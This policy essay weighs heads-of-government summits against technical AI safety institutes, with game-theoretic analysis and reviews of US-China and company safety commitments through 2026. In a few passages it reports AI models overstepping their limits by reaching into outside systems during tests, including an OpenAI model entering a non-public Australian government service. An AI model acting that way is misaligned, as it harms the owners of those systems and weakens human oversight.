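# Leader-Level Political Attention and Depoliticized Technical Venues for AI Safety

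## The dispute and the forums it concerns

Governments deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence at two levels. A *leader-level venue* is a meeting or channel in which heads of state or government take part themselves, for example to sign a declaration or speak by telephone. A *technical venue* is a body of specialists and lower-ranking officials that tests or measures AI systems, writes reports or sets standards, usually with no minister present. Both deal mostly with *frontier AI*, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

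People who want governments to take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about where to focus their efforts. Some favor heads of government, arguing that only they can make expensive promises or act in a crisis. Others favor technical bodies, which they expect to work more steadily because they are less exposed to hype and party politics. They also point to hostility to the phrase "AI safety." *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a note by the consultancy DGA Group, quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by handwringing about safety."

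### The summits and the safety institutes

The best-known leader-level venue for AI is a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England on November 1–2, 2023. The British hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A smaller session on the second day included representatives of ten countries and the European Union. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on May 21–22, 2024, where leaders met online and ministers met in person the day after. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry. The Paris summit in February 2025 was far larger, with more than 1,000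 participants from over 100 countries and several dozen heads of state. The Delhi summit in February 2026 drew at least 20 heads of state and government, according to the news report *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), and about 600,000 attendees by the Indian government's count in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Geneva will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

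These accounts use "leader" loosely, so the number of leaders at a summit is a poor measure of how much authority the attendees hold. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris to Bletchley, as Gill notes in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, and Vance to Paris. China's most prominent delegate in Paris was a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, according to Associated Press' *High-stakes AI summit in Paris* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organizers at both Bletchley and Seoul invited China only to the ministers' part of the program, so the highest-ranking sessions excluded the world's second AI power. Twenty heads of state and government came to Delhi, but attendees remarked that fewer of the top leaders who make policy were there.

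The summits also compete with other meetings for leaders' time. The G7 invited AI executives to its meeting at Évian in June 2026, and a United Nations forum on AI will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The typical technical venue is the AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems and researches how to make them safer. Britain launched one at Bletchley to build testing capability inside the state. Its first milestone, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was to be ready "to assess the next generation of models." Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The group they formed in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, did the same in December 2025, when it became the International Network for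 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

### Two claims

In testable form, the *authority claim* is that only heads of government can make some commitments and take some emergency actions. The claim is about what leaders can do, so it can be true even if they waste most of their meetings. One clear case would establish it, but the claim matters here only if that case resembles something frontier AI requires.

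The *steadiness claim* is that specialist bodies with little publicity keep working when leaders and fashions change. The claim is about what usually happens, so the survival of one institute under a hostile government, or the closure of another, is weak evidence either way. It also compares these bodies with leader-level venues, some of which have lasted. The AI summits, for example, have continued through changes of government in both London and Washington.

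The two claims are compatible. Someone could believe that only presidents can agree to halt a dangerous training run and also that only technicians will still be working on the problem in five years. The two camps disagree about where to direct limited diplomatic effort, which depends on how often AI safety requires actions that only leaders can take and how much technical bodies can achieve without them.

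### Rank, publicity and subject matter

Arguments about "high-level" attention tend not to distinguish between the participants' rank, the publicity their meeting gets and the subject they discuss, though these vary independently. A call between two presidents can stay secret for years, while a ministerial meeting can be wholly public, as in Seoul, where the ministers published a statement backed by far more countries than the leaders' statement.

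Low rank does not make a discussion technical either. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, with no leader present. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer judges that the meeting made no meaningful progress because each side expected a different conversation. Singer's proposal, published the day before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, calls for leader-level talks on a very narrow subject: how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

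Leaders can give AI a lot of attention without giving much to its dangers. The Paris summit drew high-ranking attendees and wide publicity, but according to DGA Group, the organizers removed panels on AI safety from the official program at the last minute.

The distinction also changes the remedy. The complaint that summits create hype is about publicity, so leaders could respond by meeting quietly. More press coverage would not address the complaint that an institute's findings are not binding, because that complaint is about rank.

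### Depoliticization and venue shifting

Political scientists call it *depoliticization* when politicians distance themselves from an issue. In the standard treatment, *Depoliticisation* (Flinders and Buller, 2006), politicians switch to governing the issue indirectly and try to persuade the public to stop holding them responsible for the results. Flinders and Buller separate three tactics. A government can hand decisions to an appointed body with some independence, as many have done by letting central banks set interest rates. It can bind itself to a published rule, such as a fixed exchange rate. Or it can persuade people that no choice exists, for instance because global markets leave only one option.

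Their central point is that the word misleads, because politics moves to a different arena rather than leaving the issue. Handing a matter to experts is itself a political act. Somebody chose to create the expert body, wrote its *mandate* (the formal instruction that tells a body what to do, for whom and for how long), picked its head and set its budget, and that person or a successor can undo all of it.

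An AI safety mandate involves a good deal of politics because governments disagree about what "safety" covers. China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, as Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observes, and states will never fully align on one definition. An institute that tests whether a model helps to build biological weapons, but not whether it spreads dissent or discriminates against job applicants, is applying someone's earlier decision about which harms count, even if its tests are entirely rigorous.

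Later work complicates the steadiness claim. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, in Policy & Politics, points out that the public can argue fiercely about an issue even when the government has left it to an arm's-length agency. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, describes how factions on the populist left and the nationalist right have gained ground by taking matters back from experts. On that account, insulation is temporary and may even create the grievance that ends it. Other scholars doubt that ministers want distance at all. Politicians tend to take visible charge after a terrorist attack or a natural disaster, and an AI emergency would presumably tempt them to do the same.

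*Venue shifting* is the related practice of moving an issue from one forum to another, to get a different result or to keep work going. The usual argument for shifting AI safety toward specialists is that they can talk to people whom politicians cannot. Days before the Network first met, Will LaRivee, then a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested in *AI safety concerns transcend borders* (2024) that a narrow scientific mandate could let the Network bring in Chinese experts where a policy forum could not. But moving to a technical venue can also exclude countries. The Network began without China, whereas the summits had included it from the start. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) therefore warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that summits which leaned too heavily on the Network might put China off.

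### Who leans which way

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is the most prominent recent voice on the authority side. On November 30, 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal in 2027 through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will then chair. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) backs using the presidency this way but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the Bletchley summit commissioned. At the time of the Paris summit, he said that world leaders must take the risks "much more seriously." Asialink's *China and America must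 get serious about AI Risk* calls for sustained, senior-level diplomacy between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the presidents to use their meeting to call for a government dialogue.

Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, comes closest to a pure authority view. His *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI Treaty* describes an effort to persuade "the dozen individuals" who might get the American president to lead a global treaty. If a handful of people near one leader can decide the outcome, work at lower levels is mostly a distraction.

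LaRivee's article is the clearest statement of the steadiness side. Writing in November 2024, with a new administration about to take office in Washington, LaRivee urged the Network to write itself a mandate "clear of contentious policy debates." Under this proposal, the Network would keep to evaluation methods, red-teaming and similar work, and act as a community of technical experts rather than a regulator. LaRivee expected this to bring fewer political traps and a wider circle of contributors. But the Network would still advise policymakers and standards bodies, so someone with authority must eventually act on its advice.

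Few people hold either view in its pure form. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues call for summit attendance up to the level of heads of state, and also ask the institutes to present their test results there. In *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*, the Center for AI Policy wants the technicians to use their data to convince heads of state to give safety more of their time. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argues that top representatives cannot attend every AI event or follow several workstreams at once, so the summits should stick to advanced AI and align their agenda with the institutes' work.

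The 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues credits head-of-state involvement with helping to push governments and companies into action, and also calls for technical-ministerial meetings between summits. Bengio and Singer are both among its thirty authors, although the memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. A follow-up by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, repeats the call for technical meetings out of concern that growing public engagement could take away from sustained work on frontier AI. In Britain, too, political attention and technical work appeared together. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the prime minister's warning came alongside one from the country's technical body, now the AI Security Institute, which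 found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

### What would count as evidence

The authority claim is supported by cases where ministers or officials tried to make a commitment and could not, and their heads of government then made it. An emergency power that a country's law reserves to its head of government would also support it. A declaration that places no burden on its signatories is not evidence for the claim, even if many presidents sign it. The claim is weakened if ministers, regulators or companies make equally burdensome commitments without a leader's involvement, or if leaders' promises lapse as easily as everyone else's.

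The timing of these events is easier to establish than their cause. Leaders' involvement may have prompted Britain and the United States to announce safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, but the American announcement came earlier in the same week, and having a deadline may have mattered as much as anyone's rank. Velasco and colleagues concede a similar doubt about the summit series as a whole, saying that its strong political engagement may have come from the flexible format or from the determination of the particular leaders who hosted.

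Testing the steadiness claim requires comparing a technical body's budget, staff and output before and after a change of government, alongside what leader-level venues produced over the same years. A body's name is weak evidence, and an institute that keeps running the same tests supports the claim even if it drops "safety" from its title. The claim is weakened if the institute abandons those tests under the same title, if an incoming government closes or redirects it, or if its survival depended on a leader's protection, since it then needed the political attention it was supposed to do without. Some bodies may be left alone only because nothing depends on them, so evidence of survival needs to come with evidence that a developer, a regulator or a minister acted differently because of their results.

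## Commitments that need a head of government

A technology minister who promises to restrain frontier AI can speak for only one department. The defense ministry may be buying the same systems, the trade ministry may be licensing the chips that train them, and the finance ministry has to find money for inspectors. The minister has to persuade these other departments, and the authority claim starts from the fact that a head of government can overrule all four.

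### What rank adds

American policy on AI chip exports is a recent example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions. In November 2026 he played down the differences, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A foreign government that wanted a promise about chips could not have relied on either secretary alone.

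A leader's participation matters most for commitments on weapons. The US president commands the armed forces and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that runs China's, so neither military will follow a rule on AI that its leader rejects. A leader's participation matters less for commitments on funding, because an American president needs Congress to appropriate the money and a prime minister in a coalition needs the support of partners.

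A head of government can also trade a concession in one field for a concession in another, even when no single minister is responsible for both, as with narcotics and semiconductors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earth exports and retaliation against American chipmakers. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes similar moves around the May 2026 summit, with Washington easing some controls on AI chips and Beijing suspending its controls on rare earths until November.

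*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by political scientist Robert Putnam, explains how such packages work. In a *two-level game*, a leader bargains simultaneously with foreign counterparts and with the legislators, ministries and industries at home that must accept the result. The *win-set* is the range of international deals that these domestic groups would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, and adding another issue to the talks can create an overlap.

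Putnam's main case is the economic summit at Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy but could not win the argument at home until foreign governments asked for it too. An AI deal might work the same way. A president who could not persuade American industry to accept a limit on training runs might succeed if the package also included lower tariffs.

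If the limit on training is bundled with the tariff deal, it could collapse along with that deal. Putnam also points out that a sincere leader may fail to deliver because a legislature refuses, which he calls involuntary defection. Foreign governments may not be able to distinguish this from bad faith.

Summits also impose deadlines. Officials can put off a hard choice for years, but few want their president to attend a summit with nothing to announce. Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular rhythm of the AI summits was essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments, and they cite the companies that promised in Seoul to present risk frameworks in Paris. However, a deadline guarantees only that something gets signed, and negotiators who run short of time can settle on vaguer wording.

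The last advantage of rank is the *audience cost*, the political damage a leader suffers for publicly breaking a promise. James Fearon, another political scientist, gave the standard account in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He asked how a government can convince others that it means what it says, when an insincere government would use the same words. One way is to *sink costs* by spending money up front that it cannot recover, for instance on mobilizing troops. The other is to *tie hands* by making a public statement that voters or legislators will punish the leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

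A *costly commitment* is a promise so burdensome to make or keep, or so damaging to break, that an insincere government would avoid it. One way to make such a commitment is to accept a sunk cost, for example by funding a laboratory to test AI models. Another is to tie a leader's hands, for example by having the leader sign a specific pledge on television. The pledge would bind a leader more tightly than a deputy minister because more people would notice a broken promise.

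In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that audience costs matter much in practice. They argued that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Their article is about military crises, but the point about clarity applies at least as strongly to AI declarations.

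### A worked example

A small calculation shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise has to be. Suppose that any government gains 3 units from announcing a promise, through benefits such as praise at home and goodwill abroad. A sincere government loses only 2 units by keeping the promise, because it wanted to act that way anyway, while an insincere one loses 6. Either government loses 5 by breaking it.

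| Choice | Sincere government | Insincere government |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and keep | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Announce and break, if breaking costs 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Announce and break, if breaking costs 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

When the penalty for breaking the promise is 5, the sincere government gains 1 by announcing it and keeping it. The insincere government would lose by announcing, whether it then kept the promise or broke it, so it stays silent. Observers who hear the promise can therefore conclude that the government means it.

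When the penalty for breaking a promise is 1, the insincere government gains 2 by announcing one and then breaking it. Both kinds of government now announce, so observers learn nothing from the promise. Even the sincere government would gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

The dividing line is a penalty of 3, equal to the reward for announcing. If the penalty for breaking the promise is between 2 and 3, both governments announce but only the sincere one keeps its word, so observers learn which one is sincere only later. Secrecy can push a promise into this range. If outsiders would catch a breach half the time, a penalty of 5 averages only 2.5, and the insincere government will announce and then break its promise.

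Sinking costs can make the promise a credible signal again. Suppose a government must spend 0.75 on a testing laboratory before making the promise, and loses 2.5 if it breaks the promise. The sincere government still gains 0.25 overall, while the insincere one would lose 0.25, so it does not make the promise.

A promise that a leader makes at a grand ceremony can be less informative than one made in a quiet exchange of letters. The leader's presence may raise the penalty for breaking the promise, but it also attracts more publicity, which increases the reward for making it. If the reward rises from 3 to 6 while the penalty stays at 5, an insincere government gains 1 by making the promise and breaking it, so the promise no longer shows that a government is sincere.

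These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. But we can still make the same comparison for actual promises by asking whether anyone would notice a breach and whether it would harm the signatories more than signing benefited them.

### A declaration with almost nothing to break

Britain, 27 guest countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on November 1, 2023. They recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies suited to them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

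The declaration sets no limit on any model and no deadline for governments to act. A signatory could let its companies build whatever they liked without contradicting it. Breaking it would have almost no consequences, mainly because so little would count as a breach. By the reasoning in the worked example, the American and Chinese signatures were no evidence of what either government intended to do.

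Velasco and colleagues list the international scientific report and the national safety institutes among the summits' early achievements, but these required separate decisions and money. More than six months before it hosted its summit, Britain had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. In Fearon's terms, that money was a sunk cost, and it was better evidence of British intentions than the declaration was.

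### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are much more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework for staying below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough. This promise has the strictest wording of the five examined here, and no head of government signed it.

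One part of the promise, publishing a framework, is easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their first versions before Seoul, so the summit led to nine of the twelve at most. One of those nine was a draft from xAI, which promised a revision within three months and took six. The commitments were voluntary, and no government penalized the companies that missed the date.

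Some companies later loosened their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders covered by its promise to protect its models from theft, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can rewrite one it finds inconvenient and attract less attention than it would by crossing it.

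On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a company promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the signers included Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that several Cabinet members and the Speaker of the House joined the talks.

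Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." An internal team would check that these controls worked, an external auditor or evaluator would assess them, and a committee of independent board members would oversee everyone involved. The wording on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

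All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which also signed in Seoul, are not among the six. The accord is stricter about outside evaluation, which the Seoul text mentioned only "as appropriate," but weaker in that none of its four layers of control includes a level of risk at which a company must stop.

Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves. The four layers are duties for the companies, so Trump's signature did not oblige the government to do anything. But a president can make trouble for a company in many ways, such as through contracts and export licenses. The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"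 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads that as leaving open the possibility of a tougher federal regime.

The September text had no dates. On December 3, officials from the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, agreed on some deadlines with the companies. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, in the wording that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

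None of these dates had arrived by early December 2026, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them. The sequence fits poorly with the idea that leaders supply the deadlines. After the president held the ceremony, officials took another nine weeks to make the promise specific enough that anyone could check whether it had been kept. Their work may have been easier because six companies had already signed a paper with Trump's name on it.

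### Human control of weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China's official account included the same point. The two leaders did not sign a treaty or any other document. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the agreement came in a 90-minute meeting, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

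Keeping this promise required almost no change in US policy. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the country to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a national security memo repeated the commitment a month before the Lima meeting. China probably didn't want to give a computer control of its arsenal either. Either country could break the promise with little risk of being caught, because no foreign inspector can see inside its command system.

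By the worked example's logic, the Lima statement was a poor signal. But China had refused for months to say this in public. Governments seldom hold back a concession that long if they see no downside to making it, so Beijing must have seen one, perhaps the risk of being drawn into wider arms talks. Its willingness to accept that downside is evidence of some seriousness about the subject, though not about compliance.

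The American audience cost lasted only two months. Biden then left office, and voters could not punish him for anything his successor did.

Presidents Trump and Xi took up a broader version in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet, said Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together.

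Both reports rely on American speakers, and neither quotes a joint text or a Chinese official, so it is unclear whether Beijing has published the same promise in its own words, as it did after Lima. Xi had said at the Washington summit in September that AI development should always stay "under human control," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but his remark was about AI as a whole and contained no rule for armed forces.

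Bessent's two formulations also differ, since one covers every military decision made by AI and the other covers only major operations. Neither defines what a human must do to count as involved, so an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it might qualify. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. The promise is so loose that it is hard to break, and outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

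The Shenzhen meeting is also a weak example of trading across issues. The presidents discussed trade at length, and the US Commerce Department had tightened access to AI chips that same week. But Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition." Leaders can trade concessions on chips or tariffs for a safety measure, but by his account these two did not. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish any agreed text.

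### The case against cheap promises, and the reply

Critics can fairly say that leaders mostly make promises that demand little of them. A government could break the Bletchley, Lima or Shenzhen promises without much risk of exposure, and companies face no fixed penalty for breaking theirs. This roughly fits Snyder and Borghard's argument, since a leader who wants applause and fears embarrassment will choose vague words. Basu sums up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." New texts keep coming, including a call by more than 20 leaders in September 2026 and the "Manchester Compact" that Britain proposes for 2027.

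Defenders reply that a promise that is easy to break can become harder to break later. Once a government or company has published a standard, journalists and rivals can quote it back, researchers can score how well the signatories keep it, and regulators can borrow it. Velasco and colleagues say that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. In the worked example, the penalty for breaking a promise may start at 1 and rise as other people attach consequences to it. The December deadlines for the White House Accord are a modest example.

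The other part of the reply is that leaders' public commitments help people inside their organizations. A safety researcher who wants to delay a product has a stronger argument if the chief executive has publicly promised to manage the risk, and a civil servant asking for staff can cite a prime minister's speech. Velasco and colleagues say the summits did strengthen safety teams inside AI companies and led some governments to give AI higher priority. Their memo draws on a workshop with organizers of earlier summits, and two of its authors work at Google DeepMind. They were well placed to see such effects, but they also had reasons to think well of the summits.

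OpenAI's record is a counterexample. The company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Basu recounts that, on the day of the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public promise did not give the employees who raised the warnings enough influence to change the decision. The accord now requires the company to empower an internal team to fix such problems. This helps employees more directly than a general pledge does, if the team has the authority to delay a release.

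Promises that demand little can also do harm by making stronger ones seem unnecessary. Amodei called the White House Accord only "a start." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu describes Sacks as treating the matter as settled. If legislators agree with Sacks, the accord may delay the laws its text mentions. The public standard helps only if people keep using it to ask for stronger commitments.

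### What officials could have done without leaders

Officials could have produced the Bletchley Declaration without heads of government. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, who was evidently senior enough to endorse it, and the text came out on the summit's first day, before the smaller session for leaders. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's personal interest may still explain why so many governments came.

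The Seoul commitments depended more on companies than on presidents. Ministers could have collected the signatures if they could offer a prominent occasion and a date. Companies have also gone further than either company accord without any leader's signature, by slowing development, which costs them far more than hiring an auditor. In September 2026, before the White House meeting, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development, according to ABC News.

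But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead as a result. An American company can restrain itself, but neither it nor, in practice, an American technology official can get Chinese competitors to do the same. Securing that restraint is the most plausible role for heads of government in frontier AI. The White House Accord did not attempt it, since all six companies are American. Trump probably helped get fierce rivals to negotiate together, but the task force could have negotiated the same four layers of control without him.

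The Shenzhen understanding is harder to judge because the two governments have not published what they agreed. It is unclear whether they have a mutual rule or only a shared sentiment. A defense ministry can write rules for its own forces, and a Pentagon directive has called for human judgment over the use of force since 2012, but a mutual rule with China would need approval from both commanders in chief.

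The meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima is the best evidence for the authority claim. In a paper for a 2022 UN conference, American, British and French diplomats had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so three nuclear powers made the commitment without a summit. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, and China did not. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed similar language at a ministerial conference on military AI in Seoul, but China attended and declined to endorse it. Xi accepted the principle two months later in Lima.

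Officials had asked and failed, and then the leaders succeeded, as the authority claim predicts. Other explanations are possible. Beijing may have preferred a bilateral statement to a text that Washington's allies had helped write, or it may have saved an easy concession for Biden's last meeting with Xi. Even if rank made the difference, it secured a promise that neither government found burdensome. Halting a large training run or admitting foreign inspectors to an AI laboratory would be far more burdensome, and none of the five promises commits a government to either.

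## Responding to an AI emergency

The authority claim also covers emergencies, such as an AI system disabling a power grid or spreading copies of itself across the internet. It holds for some parts of an emergency and not others, because the people who notice a problem are rarely the ones who trace it, report it abroad or shut systems down.

### Five stages

An emergency has roughly five stages, though they overlap and officials may return to earlier ones as they learn more.

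| Stage | What has to happen | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the problem and judges how serious it is | Specialists |
| Attribution | Investigators find out which system caused it, who runs that system and whether anyone intended harm | Specialists, plus political approval for a public accusation against a state |
| Warning | One government alerts another | Duty officers, if leaders have authorized them in advance |
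| Decision | Someone chooses a response | The owner of a system for ordinary measures, a head of government for military force or a request to another leader |
| Containment | Engineers isolate, repair or shut down systems | Specialists, with legal authority behind them if an owner refuses |

A near miss in spring 2026 shows why detection is specialist work. During the US-Iran conflict, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, takes this account from a CNN report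 based on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

A president could have canceled the boarding but would have relied on the same false report. Involving the White House earlier might have made things worse, because officers find it harder to withdraw a warning once a president has acted on it.

Attribution can be difficult because even the people running an AI system may not know at first what it has done. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The intrusion could have looked like spying or ordinary crime to Australian officials,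 and political leaders in Canberra and Washington would have needed OpenAI's engineers to determine the cause.

Warning a foreign government is more political, because a useful warning reveals sensitive information. It may reveal that a laboratory lost control of a model, or that an intelligence agency was watching the other country's networks. An engineer can't authorize that disclosure, but a head of government can decide in advance what duty officers may send, so they can send it without waking the leader. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so a warning sent from Beijing at 3 p.m. would arrive in Washington at 2 a.m.

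Leaders matter most at the decision stage, and only for some decisions. A company can withdraw its own model and a hospital can disconnect its own network, but neither can order a military strike or persuade Xi Jinping to shut down a Chinese laboratory.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

An *incident channel* is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, along with a dialogue on AI.

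In May, Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing good reason to send people who will reveal little. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators suspected the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

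On September 20, four days before the two presidents met in Washington, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

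China's commerce ministry later described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why both governments then promised a "next" exchange. It also means the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, which had reached their eighth round. Trade negotiators meet often, which gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks too.

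The agreement came out so late that some commentary missed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) described the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement in *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology. The post was last updated at 5:50 p.m. Washington time on September 25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared shortly before midnight that day and announced both the dialogue and the channel.

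China published its own list of outcomes the following day. The two texts agree on substance but differ in wording. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," while the ministry promised it "in November 2026," so only the American wording allowed for a meeting before November.

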